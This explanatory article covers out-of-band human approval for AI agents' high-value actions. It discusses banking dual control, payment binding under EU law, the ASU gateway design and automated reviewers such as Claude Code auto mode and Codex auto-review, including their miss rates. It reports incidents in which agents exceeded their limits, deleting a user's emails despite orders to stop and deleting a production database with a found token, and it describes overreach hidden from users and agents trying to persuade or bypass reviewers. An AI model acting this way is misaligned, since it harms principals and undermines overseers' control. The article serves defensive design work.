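# Out-of-band human approval for high-value actions by AI agents

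## What out-of-band approval is and where it comes from

Out-of-band human approval is a safeguard for AI systems that can act as well as answer questions. Before such a system makes a large payment or deletes a database, a person must approve that exact action on a channel the system cannot use. The idea predates these systems, since banks have long had one employee enter a payment and another release it. Confirming a transfer on a phone is another version of it.

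An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a payment or email service, on someone's behalf. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for and whose authority it uses. The model produces a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in the details, and ordinary software around the model carries out the call. For example, a company's agent for handling supplier bills might receive an invoice for 48,000 euros. The agent reads the invoice and produces a call to the payment tool with the payee's name, the account number, the amount and the date. If nothing intervenes, the software sends the money.

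An approval pause fits between the call and its execution. Suppose the company has set an *approval threshold*, the rule that decides which requests must wait, at 10,000 euros. The invoice exceeds it, so an *approval gateway*, software outside the agent, holds the request, sends it to an *approver* and makes the payment only if the approver agrees. The pause is meant for *high-value actions*, those whose cost, reach or irreversibility makes a mistake serious. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends letting an agent read data without stopping, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval, which may be out-of-band, for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders.

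### A yes in the chat and a yes on the phone

The simplest way for an agent to ask for approval is in the conversation that is already open. The agent writes that it is about to pay a supplier 48,000 euros, and an employee types "yes". This is *in-channel confirmation*, in which the answer comes in the same chat or terminal that the agent uses. The agent words the question, and anyone or anything that can write in the chat can supply the answer. The employee also has to judge the payment by the agent's description alone, which may look normal even if the agent misread the account number or a forged invoice misled it. The description may also look normal in cases of *overreach*, when an agent goes beyond the task it was given and reports only the part that its user expected.

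In *out-of-band approval*, the gateway sends the agent's request over a channel that the agent cannot write to or answer on, for example to the finance manager's phone. The manager reads an *approval card*, the screen that shows the request, and accepts or refuses it there.

Moving the approve button to the manager's phone is not enough if the agent still writes the description shown there. The agent can't tap the button, but the manager is approving its description rather than the payment itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) therefore sets a strict test. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent still cannot produce the approval, and if the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. A separate channel helps meet the first condition. The second requires *binding*, which means that an approval is valid only for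 the exact request approved.

Approval systems often use a second device as the separate channel, but it is uncertain how much the device itself adds. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, it had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. However, the experiments used simulations and language models as approvers, not people, and a confirmation on the agent's machine is no longer independent once that machine is compromised.

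### Dual control

Dual control is a banking practice that splits the task of making a payment between two people. FNB Alaska's *What is dual control?*, a help page for bank customers, defines it as requiring a second, independent user to confirm and release each transfer that the first user starts. In a typical online banking system, the first user's order waits in a queue of pending payments until a colleague logs in with a separate username and password and approves it.

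Banks need to check wire transfers before sending them because settlement over Fedwire, the main US service for large transfers, is immediate and irrevocable. US bank examiners use a checklist, FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), that covers more than approval by a second person. They check whether different staff set up access rights, enter payment orders and approve them, and that nobody who may send wires holds more than one set of credentials. They also look at dollar limits for the employees who enter or approve orders, and at the procedure for new payees.

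Most of this applies to the invoice. The agent enters the payment and the finance manager releases it. The agent must not have credentials that let it log in as the manager, because it could then fill both roles. Someone other than the agent must also set the 10,000-euro threshold and name the approvers, for the same reason that FDIC examiners treat managing access rights as a separate role.

A second approver helps partly because an attacker is less likely to deceive two people than one. LexBlog's *Court Rejects Transactional Analysis as Requirement for Commercially Reasonable Security Procedure* (2014) reproduces the reasoning of the Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in a case about one bank's security procedures. A thief with one employee's password would still need "a second, wholly independent set of identifying information", and the court thought it quite unlikely that two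 employees of one company would fall for the same deceptive email. This argument applies only partly to an agent and its approver, because they can have independent credentials but still rely on the same evidence. If the manager can check the request only against the forged invoice that the agent used, the approval adds little protection.

### The second factor

A phone check may involve only the person who entered the payment. South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval*, a guide for business customers, describes this kind of check for payments that need no dual approval but exceed an amount set by the bank. The person who entered the payment receives a call or text and confirms it. This gives the bank better evidence of that person's identity, but nobody else reviews the payment. When an AI agent enters the payment, the call or text has to go to someone other than the agent.

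The check in that guide is a second authentication factor. A factor is something a person knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. A second factor is valuable when it is independent of the first. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a customer who types both a password and a one-time code into the same fraudulent web page. The two factors then protect the customer no better than one would. Similarly, a code generator installed on the machine where the agent runs would be a reasonable second factor for a person logging in, but it doesn't protect against the agent if the agent can read the codes.

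The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, define an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that communicates with the verifier (the system that checks the login) over an independent, secondary channel. Both channels may end on one device if it leaks nothing from one to the other without the user's participation. A code works once and expires within ten minutes. NIST stopped accepting a method in which users compare two codes and then tap "approve", because people tapped without comparing. This was an early sign of the *approval fatigue* that agents may cause on a larger scale.

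Email does not qualify under these guidelines because a password alone may open the mailbox, and others may intercept or reroute messages in transit. AWS, however, lets a workflow email approval requests to a reviewer. This difference matters for the invoice because suppliers send bills by email, so an accounts-payable agent may well have access to a company mailbox. A channel that the agent can read and write is not out-of-band, however well the mail provider protects it. NIST was writing about logins, where one person uses both channels. With an agent, a program uses one channel and a person uses the other, so whether the person's channel is out-of-band depends on whether the program can reach it.

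By 2011 US banking regulators were recommending both dual control and out-of-band checks. Mondaq's list of controls from that year's guidance on online banking includes approval by two customer users through different access devices, out-of-band verification, value thresholds and restrictions on payees. The guidance text at the Federal Reserve counted any electronic movement of funds to other parties as a high-risk transaction, whatever the amount. Regulators rescinded the OCC bulletin that issued the guidance, *Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2011), and replaced it in 2021.

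### What you see is what you sign

A manager with an independent device can still approve the wrong payment if the screen shows one payment and the device signs another. The requirement that rules this out is called "what you see is what you sign". According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen coined the phrase in 1998 for digital signatures. It requires that the text on the screen be authentic and that the user be able to sign it only if nobody has tampered with it.

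The principle "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is hard to achieve. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that it is strictly false, because a signer never sees the bits that the signature covers, only one possible representation of them. Josang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS*, focus on the computer that does the signing. If it malfunctions or someone manipulates it, strong cryptography does not help, and the signer may be wrongly held liable. The thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes "blind signing" with Estonia's national identity card, in which a website supplies only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document, and the cardholder signs it but cannot check which document it came from.

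Kodathala and colleagues point out that, with agents, the display nobody should trust is usually the agent's own chat or terminal. In the design they favour, the gateway draws the card from the tool call itself, and the manager's phone signs a *request digest*, a short fingerprint computed from the request that changes if any detail of the request changes. The manager needs both, because the digest alone would leave them in the position of the Estonian cardholder, and the card alone would give them no assurance that the payment it showed was the payment that ran.

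### Dynamic linking

European payment law combines the independent factor with the accurate display. The rule, known as dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which binds banks and other payment service providers. When a payer confirms a remote electronic payment, the provider must make them aware of the amount and the payee. The confirmation generates an authentication code that must be specific to that amount and payee, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Providers must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen throughout the process, and under Article 4 they may accept each code only once.

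The regulation does not require a particular technology. Its fourth recital mentions one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The European Banking Authority (EBA) has added that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code.

Suppose the finance manager confirms a payment of 48,000 euros to the supplier under these rules. If the order that reaches the bank names a different payee, the code does not match and the bank must reject it. The same happens if two digits change places and the order reads 84,000 euros. If a software fault submits the correct payment twice, the second attempt fails because the bank has already accepted the code. An ordinary login code would not catch the changed payee or amount, because it is evidence only that the manager was present, not of what the manager agreed to.

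Dynamic linking doesn't help when the payment details were wrong from the start. If the invoice is forged and the manager accepts the payee printed on it, the code is valid for the payment the forger wanted. The rule also covers only the amount and the payee. Those details matter most in a payment, but the dangerous detail in a deletion may be the folder name, and in a software release it may be the server, so an agent's approval has to be bound to the whole request.

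Even in banking, an approval code does not always cover every detail of a payment. The code for a batch must be specific to the total and to the specified payees, but it need not be specific to the amount each payee receives. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA noted that one file might contain thousands of account numbers. A company that approves the 48,000-euro invoice together with twenty others would need a further check on the individual amounts.

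The invoice example shows how the mechanism works, but the law might not require this company to use it. Article 17 lets providers skip strong customer authentication, the two-factor procedure that includes dynamic linking, for dedicated corporate payment processes that the authorities consider at least as secure.

### How common the pause is, and who should answer it

Approval pauses are already common in agent software. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had runtime approval, their term for any mechanism that pauses the agent for a human decision. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, and 14 let people write rules for it.

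Wang and colleagues did not count out-of-band approval separately. Most of the prompts they describe show a single command, usually where the agent runs, which is in-channel confirmation. Approval on a channel closed to the agent is therefore probably much rarer than 15 in 21. The survey covered coding, computer-use and enterprise platforms, so it has little bearing on accounts payable. It also relied on public documentation, which may omit internal safeguards.

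Developers who agree that an agent should pause before a high-value action still disagree about who should decide whether it proceeds. Some want a person to decide on each exact request above the threshold. Others want an *automated reviewer*, a model or classifier, to decide instead. A third group wants a person to set *standing limits*, which permit in advance any action within stated bounds such as payee, amount and period. Software would then let through whatever fits those limits.

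Earlier versions of all of these appear in the European Commission's regulation, which requires confirmation of each payment by default and treats the alternatives as exemptions. A provider may skip confirmation if its automated risk analysis rates the payment as low-risk, but only while the amount and the provider's fraud rate stay under set ceilings. It may also skip confirmation for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, or for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, if the payer passed the full procedure when setting up the list or the series. The supplier's invoice, at 48,000 euros, is far too large for the risk-analysis exemption. Either of the other two could cover it if the company has put the supplier on its trusted list or has set up a series of equal payments to it.

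The three views differ on whether an agent can end up approving its own request (*self-approval*), for instance through a reviewer it controls or limits it can edit. They also differ on what the approver must see for an approval to mean anything, whether people still catch bad requests when requests arrive as fast as agents work, and who is accountable if the 48,000 euros go to the wrong account even though every approval was in order.

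## The case for a person approving each exact request

Supporters of per-request approval distinguish between telling an agent to ask first and blocking the action until a person approves it. A company can instruct its agent not to send any payment above 10,000 euros without confirmation. The model processes that instruction along with the rest of its input, including the invoice, and usually follows it. When it doesn't, the payment can still go out because the payment tool still works. If only a gateway outside the agent holds the bank credentials, no money moves until the gateway has a valid approval, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

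mightbesaad, in *The missing primitive*, a post on a site for software developers, puts the argument in six words: "Instructions are advice. They don't bind." The author is promoting an approval tool but also gives a warning that applies to that tool. If a company installs it and merely tells the agent to call it before doing anything destructive, the company has added one more instruction that the agent may not follow. The payment or deletion itself has to be out of the agent's reach until someone approves.

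### Two failures in 2026

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that manages its user's mail and calendar, deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting emails when she connected it to her main inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of the messages in which Yue ordered it to stop. The agent kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

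Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed writes that the full inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial, and mentions "compaction effects". Compaction replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary when the session outgrows the amount of text the model can handle. An instruction that the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. A gateway in front of the mail server would have kept working because it doesn't rely on the model's copy of the rules. Yue's phone did not help because her messages went into the agent's own chat instead of a separate channel.

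The other case, at PocketOS, did more damage. The company makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, its coding agent deleted the production database, which held the live bookings. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* recounts that it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then took nine seconds to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, that also held the latest backups. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

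PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had configured the agent with explicit safety rules, and it later listed the ones it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question. The wording of the rule is more informative. ICAEW, a chartered accountants' institute, quotes a version that forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a storage volume at a cloud provider is not a git command. The model has to work out how far a rule in a prompt extends, whereas a gateway in front of the deletion function applies to every call.

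Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The deletion request was therefore authenticated, and nothing outside the model stopped Railway's system from carrying it out as it would any other. Railway already had a delay that let customers undo deletions, but it did not cover requests that arrived by this route. Tom's Hardware reports that the delay now covers them.

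These cases are good evidence that an instruction is not enough, but weaker evidence that a person must approve each request. A token without permission to delete would have saved the PocketOS database, and so would the delay. Yue was trying to stop her agent, so she would have refused a gateway's approval request, but nobody knows whether an approver at PocketOS would have done the same.

### The invoice, step by step

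Agent Step-Up (ASU), the reference design by Kodathala and colleagues, is a full example of such a gateway. The agent has no bank credentials, only a session token that lets it send requests to the gateway. To pay the invoice, it sends a tool call with the payee, account number, amount, currency and date. It may add an explanation in its own words.

The gateway first puts the call in a standard form, because software can write the same payment in several ways, for example with the fields in a different order, and each version would have a different fingerprint. ASU's record lists the tool, the kind of action (here a payment), every argument with its type, and every account or recipient involved. It also includes the principal, the agent, the session, and the times of issue and expiry, but not the agent's explanation. The gateway writes this record under RFC 8785, a public rule for turning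 the same data into the same bytes every time. The payment tool accepts a fixed list of fields, so the gateway rejects a call with an unknown field. A call may contain only one amount and one currency.

Next, the gateway checks the record against the company's policy, which can allow a call, deny it or require approval. At 48,000 euros the policy requires approval. The gateway stores the record, *R*, and computes the request digest:

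*h* = SHA-256(*R*)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one character of the input produces an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. The agent gets back only an identifier for the pending approval, not the card or the data that the manager's phone will sign.

The gateway serves the card directly to the finance manager's phone. The manager reads the supplier's name, the account number and the amount, and accepts. The phone then asks for a fingerprint or a PIN and signs with a passkey, a private key kept on the device. The phone signs a value, called a challenge, that the gateway has computed for this approval alone:

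*c* = SHA-256(label, *h*, approval identifier, nonce, *g*)

The label is fixed text that marks the signature as an ASU approval. The nonce is a random number that the gateway uses only once. The last item, *g*, is empty unless the manager has ticked a box to allow similar payments, when it is the digest of that wider permission. The gateway puts these five items in the standard form too, so that two different approvals cannot produce the same challenge. Passkeys follow WebAuthn, the web standard for signing in without a password, so the manager can use an ordinary phone.

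The gateway checks the signature against the manager's public key and keeps the signature as a receipt. When the agent comes back with its identifier, the gateway checks that the approval is unused and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both use it. The gateway then makes the payment from the record it stored earlier. On a laptop, ASU took about 3.5 milliseconds to hold a call and about the same to verify a signature, so almost all the delay comes from waiting for the manager.

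### When the account number changes

Suppose one digit of the account number changes after the manager has approved. The agent may have misread the number when it reread the invoice, or acted on a forged email about the supplier moving banks. The agent returns with the approval identifier and the new details. The gateway puts the details in the standard form and computes a digest, which differs from *h*. It then refuses the payment and returns an error reporting the mismatch.

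The manager's signature would not work for the new payment either. It covers a challenge that contains *h*, and a challenge for the new payment would contain the new digest, so the signature check would fail. The agent can submit the changed payment as a new request, but that restarts the procedure, and the manager gets a new card showing the new account number.

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU against four kinds of change after approval: altering the details, using one approval twice, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link between approval and execution. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and none succeeded against ASU. They note that this result is expected, since an approval that does not name the action can authorise a different one. The tests therefore mainly check that the program follows its design.

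### Expiry, timeout and refusal

An approval needs an expiry time because the facts behind it can change. Two days after the manager approves the payment, the company may already have paid the invoice another way, or the supplier may have reported that someone is forging its bills. ASU's record includes an expiry time for this reason. The right length depends on the work. The ten minutes NIST allows for a login code would be too short for a manager who is in meetings all morning, but if an approval lasts a month, the reasons for giving it could stop being true before it expires.

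If the manager never answers, the gateway must refuse the payment. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning that no money is sent if approval is missing, late or invalid. *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a page from Auth0, which sells login services, describes a flow in which the agent continues with other tasks while it waits. An accounts-payable agent, for example, could process smaller bills. The company still risks paying late when the manager is on holiday, so it needs a deputy with the authority to approve payments.

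A refusal should end the request. The July version of *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal that may still change), makes an authorization permanently unusable once someone has used or refused it. The agent can still make a new request for the same invoice, so ASU locks a requester out after three refusals.

Because each approval can be used only once, a failed connection may make a second approval necessary. Suppose the gateway marks the approval as used, sends the payment to the bank and receives no reply. The bank may or may not have paid. The gateway must not retry on the same approval, because the company could then pay 48,000 euros twice. Someone has to check with the bank and, if the payment did not go through, ask the manager for a new approval.

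### Four designs compared

ASU is one of several designs for approving an agent's exact request. The designs differ most in what the approver signs, if anything, and in who supplies the details on the approver's screen.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a 2021 specification from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards. It lets a program ask an authorization server to contact a user on another device. In the version for agents that Auth0 describes, the agent sends the server its proposed action. The server notifies the user by push message, email or text and passes the answer back to the agent, which then acts. The developer's code writes the message for the user. In Auth0's sample, the message is a fixed question with a blank that the agent's tool call fills in.

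A companion standard from 2023, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces such a sentence with structured fields, which could hold the payee and the amount. But Kodathala and colleagues point out that the system making the request still supplies those details. The user also signs nothing, and approval produces a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The payment service therefore has to compare the token with the invoice payment before it sends the money. If it only checks that the token is valid, the manager's approval does not limit which payment runs.

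Microsoft's design is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that enforces a company's policy on what an agent does. Microsoft (2026) argues for enforcing policy on each action. The toolkit's ADR 0030, an architecture decision record that Microsoft accepted in June 2026, sets out how approvals work. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the toolkit computes a digest of the whole action, uses up each approval at execution and fails closed. It keeps a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and it does not count a language model's output as a human approval. However, the approver does not sign the action, and the developer who installs the toolkit decides what the card looks like and where the approver answers.

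In their tests, ADR 0030 was the strongest design from another organisation, and it blocked a request whose details changed after approval. They found one flaw in the digest. The program formats decimal numbers as Python does, not as RFC 8785 requires, so a checker written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. The error can block a valid payment but cannot let a changed one through. A company could avoid it by recording amounts in whole cents.

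The third design, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), addresses the credential as well as the request. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) object to "authorization by exposure", in which an agent gets permission to act by receiving a reusable secret such as a password or access token. PocketOS is an example, because anything that could read the token could use it to delete the volume. In SUDP the agent proposes an operation, and the approver's device signs the digest of that operation together with a fresh value. A separate program, the custodian, then performs the operation and returns only the result.

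The custodian stores the bank credential in encrypted form and cannot decrypt it alone. When the manager approves the invoice, the phone also releases a key, which the custodian uses to unlock the credential for this payment. The custodian therefore cannot make the payment without the approval, and someone who copied its disk would have nothing usable. Someone who could read its memory during a payment might still get the credential, and only special hardware prevents that. Yu and colleagues claim proofs for six of the seven security properties they define, all except protection against this memory attack. Their reference implementation adds less than a millisecond per call.

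SUDP does not guarantee that a person decides. Yu and colleagues write "authorizer" instead of "user" because another agent may fill the role. A signature is evidence that a particular key was used, so a company that wants a person to approve an invoice must also make sure a person holds the key.

| Design | What the approver signs | Who supplies the details the approver sees |
|---|---|---|
| CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests | Nothing; the server issues a bearer token after a yes | The system that makes the request |
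| ADR 0030 | Nothing; the toolkit ties the approval to a digest of the action | The developer's application |
| SUDP | The digest of the operation and a fresh value | The agent proposes the operation, and the approver reviews it |
| ASU | A challenge that contains the request digest | The gateway, from the stored request |

### What the proof of ASU covers

Kodathala and colleagues define seven properties that an approval should have. The first, agent independence, means that nothing the agent can reach, including its chat and the machine it runs on, can read, produce or answer the approval. The invoice example has already shown binding, freshness and single use. Under trusted rendering, trusted code must draw the card from the request, apart from one box marked as the agent's explanation, and different requests must produce different cards.

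Non-repudiation means that an outsider can use only the manager's public key to check that the manager's device signed this digest. It does not establish whether the manager understood the payment. If the manager has also allowed similar payments, scope integrity requires each later payment to match the approved one in every detail except those the manager has explicitly allowed to vary within set limits. Flood resistance limits how many requests an agent can show the manager.

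The design was modelled in Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a protocol over an unlimited number of sessions and treats the cryptography as unbreakable. In the model, a hostile agent chooses every request and explanation and sees everything the gateway sends back. Tamarin confirmed that a payment can run only if the approver has already approved it, and that each approval leads to at most one payment. All 53 statements it checked came out as predicted, including some about deliberately weakened designs that were expected to be false.

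The result on prior approval rests on three assumptions:

- The manager decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person who holds the device can register the first passkey for an account. Otherwise an agent could register one and approve its own payments.
- The web page that asks the phone to sign shows the card that belongs to that signature. A passkey device does not display what it signs, so the manager cannot check this.

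If the model omits any one of these three assumptions, Tamarin finds an attack. Without the first, the manager relies on the agent's description when approving a payment. The signature correctly covers the real payment, but that is not the payment the manager meant to approve. The single-use result holds without any of the three assumptions.

If the design is weakened by removing the step that marks an approval as used, the only failure is that an approval can be used more than once. If a secret key shared by the gateway and the phone replaces the passkey, only non-repudiation fails, because anyone who can check an approval could also have created it.

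The proof applies to a model of ASU. The software itself is about 5,600 lines of Python, and a programming error could break a property proved for the model. The model also leaves out expiry times and the free text that a wider permission may allow.

*Approve What, Exactly?* is a preprint from SportsVision AI, a small company in Minnesota, and extends an earlier gateway by its first author. The company used its own design as the standard of comparison, but it has published the code and data so others can repeat the work. The experiments used only simulated approvers, with error rates the researchers assumed, so they cannot show how often a finance manager would stop a bad payment.

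### What existing agent software does

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, the software packages that developers use to build and run agents. They ran test programs against nine and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They counted approval mechanisms rather than runtimes, because some runtimes have more than one way to ask a person for approval and one has none. They could measure binding in eight mechanisms, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

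Three mechanisms passed: the one in the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval function for code, and the one in the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Google's ADK rejected confirmations that did not match the request, but it did not protect the saved request from someone able to edit its database. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and an approval function in CrewAI failed because they did not reliably ensure that the details that ran were the ones the person had approved. The CrewAI gap was minor. Agno's was already public, and the audit found it still present in the newest release tested. Even the three that passed leave the approval within the agent's reach by default, so passing this test does not make them out-of-band.

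The mechanisms often failed to fully enforce single use of an approval. In five of them, the only record that an approval had been used was in the run's saved state. If a developer restored an earlier state after a crash, the software could run the action again on the same approval. An accounts-payable agent built this way could accidentally pay an invoice twice.

As far as the researchers could tell from the programming interfaces, no runtime produced an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store each approval as an unsigned value in their own data. If an auditor asked whether the manager had approved the 48,000 euros, the company could show only its own database, which someone with access might have edited. A signed receipt would at least show whose device approved the payment. The August version of *EP Authorization Receipts* proposes such a receipt, which other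 organisations could check without relying on the company or its agent software.

The audit covered eight mechanisms, too few to estimate a failure rate for the market, and did not include the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. It also tested each package's approval step as shipped, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps, for example by giving each approval its own expiry and single-use number. Still, a company that buys or builds an agent cannot assume that the agent's approve button is binding.

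### A binding approval can still be a mistake

Like dynamic linking, a binding approval does not protect against a forged invoice if the manager accepts the account number printed on it. Kodathala and colleagues call an independent approval necessary but not sufficient, because a person can approve a harmful action even when the card describes it accurately.

The PocketOS incident shows that an exact request can still be uninformative. The deletion command identified the storage volume only by a string of letters and digits. A person asked to approve it might well have agreed, believing that the volume belonged to the test environment. Information Age quotes Crane as saying that the missing warnings included "this volume contains production data, are you sure?" A gateway can add such a warning only if someone has specified which volumes hold production data.

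Supporters of approving each request can concede all this and still argue that binding helps. Without it, a manager who decides correctly can end up authorising the wrong payment. Binding leaves only errors in the decision, which a company can work to reduce. It can require the manager to call the supplier on a number already on file before approving a new account, or have the gateway show the account the company last paid. The language models in the ASU experiments refused far more bad requests when the gateway built the card from the request, so the card's content matters to automated approvers. But those models also had a statement of the user's task to compare with the card. A manager with a forged invoice has nothing comparable unless the company keeps its own record of what it ordered and whom it owes.

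Approval also protects only the requests that reach the approver. A threshold of 10,000 euros for each payment needs a second limit on the total over a period, or a series of smaller payments could add up to a large one without anyone being asked to approve them. ASU's default settings include such a limit, requiring a new approval after five actions, or 200 dollars in total, within ten minutes. Reading data does not count toward the limit.

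The drawback is more interruptions. On 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs for testing agents, designs with binding completed every task and asked for approval 0.75 times per task on average. That rate may suit someone who uses an agent as an assistant. But an accounts-payable agent that pays several hundred bills at the end of the month would exceed ASU's default limit within the first few, and the manager would have to approve much of the batch card by card.

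## The case for an automated reviewer

A manager with hundreds of cards to approve may stop reading them properly, or may raise the threshold so that fewer arrive. Supporters of an automated reviewer want a second model to take over most of this work, because it can examine every request as fast as the agent makes it and refer only the few that need a person. In *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Vorwerck (2026) argues that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

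Figures from OpenAI support this argument. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer, and must ask before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted a person. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so three requests reached the user.

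Supporters also doubt that people were reviewing much before. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command. For these users, even an imperfect reviewer would be an improvement.

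### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the automated reviewer in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the software sorts the agent's tool calls into three groups:

- Reading and searching files changes nothing, so these calls run at once. So do calls that the user's own rules allow, unless a rule is broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because a developer can inspect them later in version control.
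- Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

A payment tool is an outside service, so a call to pay the 48,000-euro invoice would go to the classifier. In spring 2026 the classifier ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and reasoning because an agent could otherwise persuade the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the payment. Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, because they may contain *prompt injection*, planted text that redirects an agent from its task.

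Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

Withholding tool results prevents the classifier from catching some errors. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay this week's bills. The classifier receives that request and a call with the payee, account number and amount, but not the invoice. It can judge whether paying a supplier fits the request, but not whether the agent copied the account number correctly. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the classifier.

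The classifier first checks the call against more than twenty blocking rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion or sending internal data outside. It then applies any exceptions and considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. The classifier does this in up to two passes. The first gives only a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the call, the second reasons step by step about the same input and makes the decision.

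After a refusal, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in the session, it stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends.

An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent, whose reviewer would then treat the first agent's instructions as the user's. The classifier therefore checks the delegated task at handoff, when it can still compare that task with the user's request. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

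### Rollout

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, and on 14 August made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. It stayed opt-in on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

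The default has spread since then. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283, whereas earlier versions limited this to the four plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow on Pro, Max and Team. It promised Enterprise administrators an email before the default changes for their organisations.

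### Reviewers from other developers

OpenAI released its reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review* describes it as a second Codex agent that decides only on requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this job should be separate from the main agent's because the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval as an obstacle.

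This reviewer receives tool results as well as messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing information. It could compare the account number in the payment call with the one on the invoice, but it would also be exposed to any instructions a forger had written into the invoice. OpenAI and Anthropic have made opposite choices about this trade-off.

Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. This resembles an out-of-band approval that is bound to one action and can be used once, but the user gives it in the terminal where the agent runs, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from its staff's sessions and refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

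Qwen Code, another coding agent, has a similar feature. According to its guide, *Auto Mode*, the agent goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or if the classifier is unavailable twice in a row.

### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

In spring 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach from their sessions, and 1,000 generated attempts to send private data outside.

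| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Generated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

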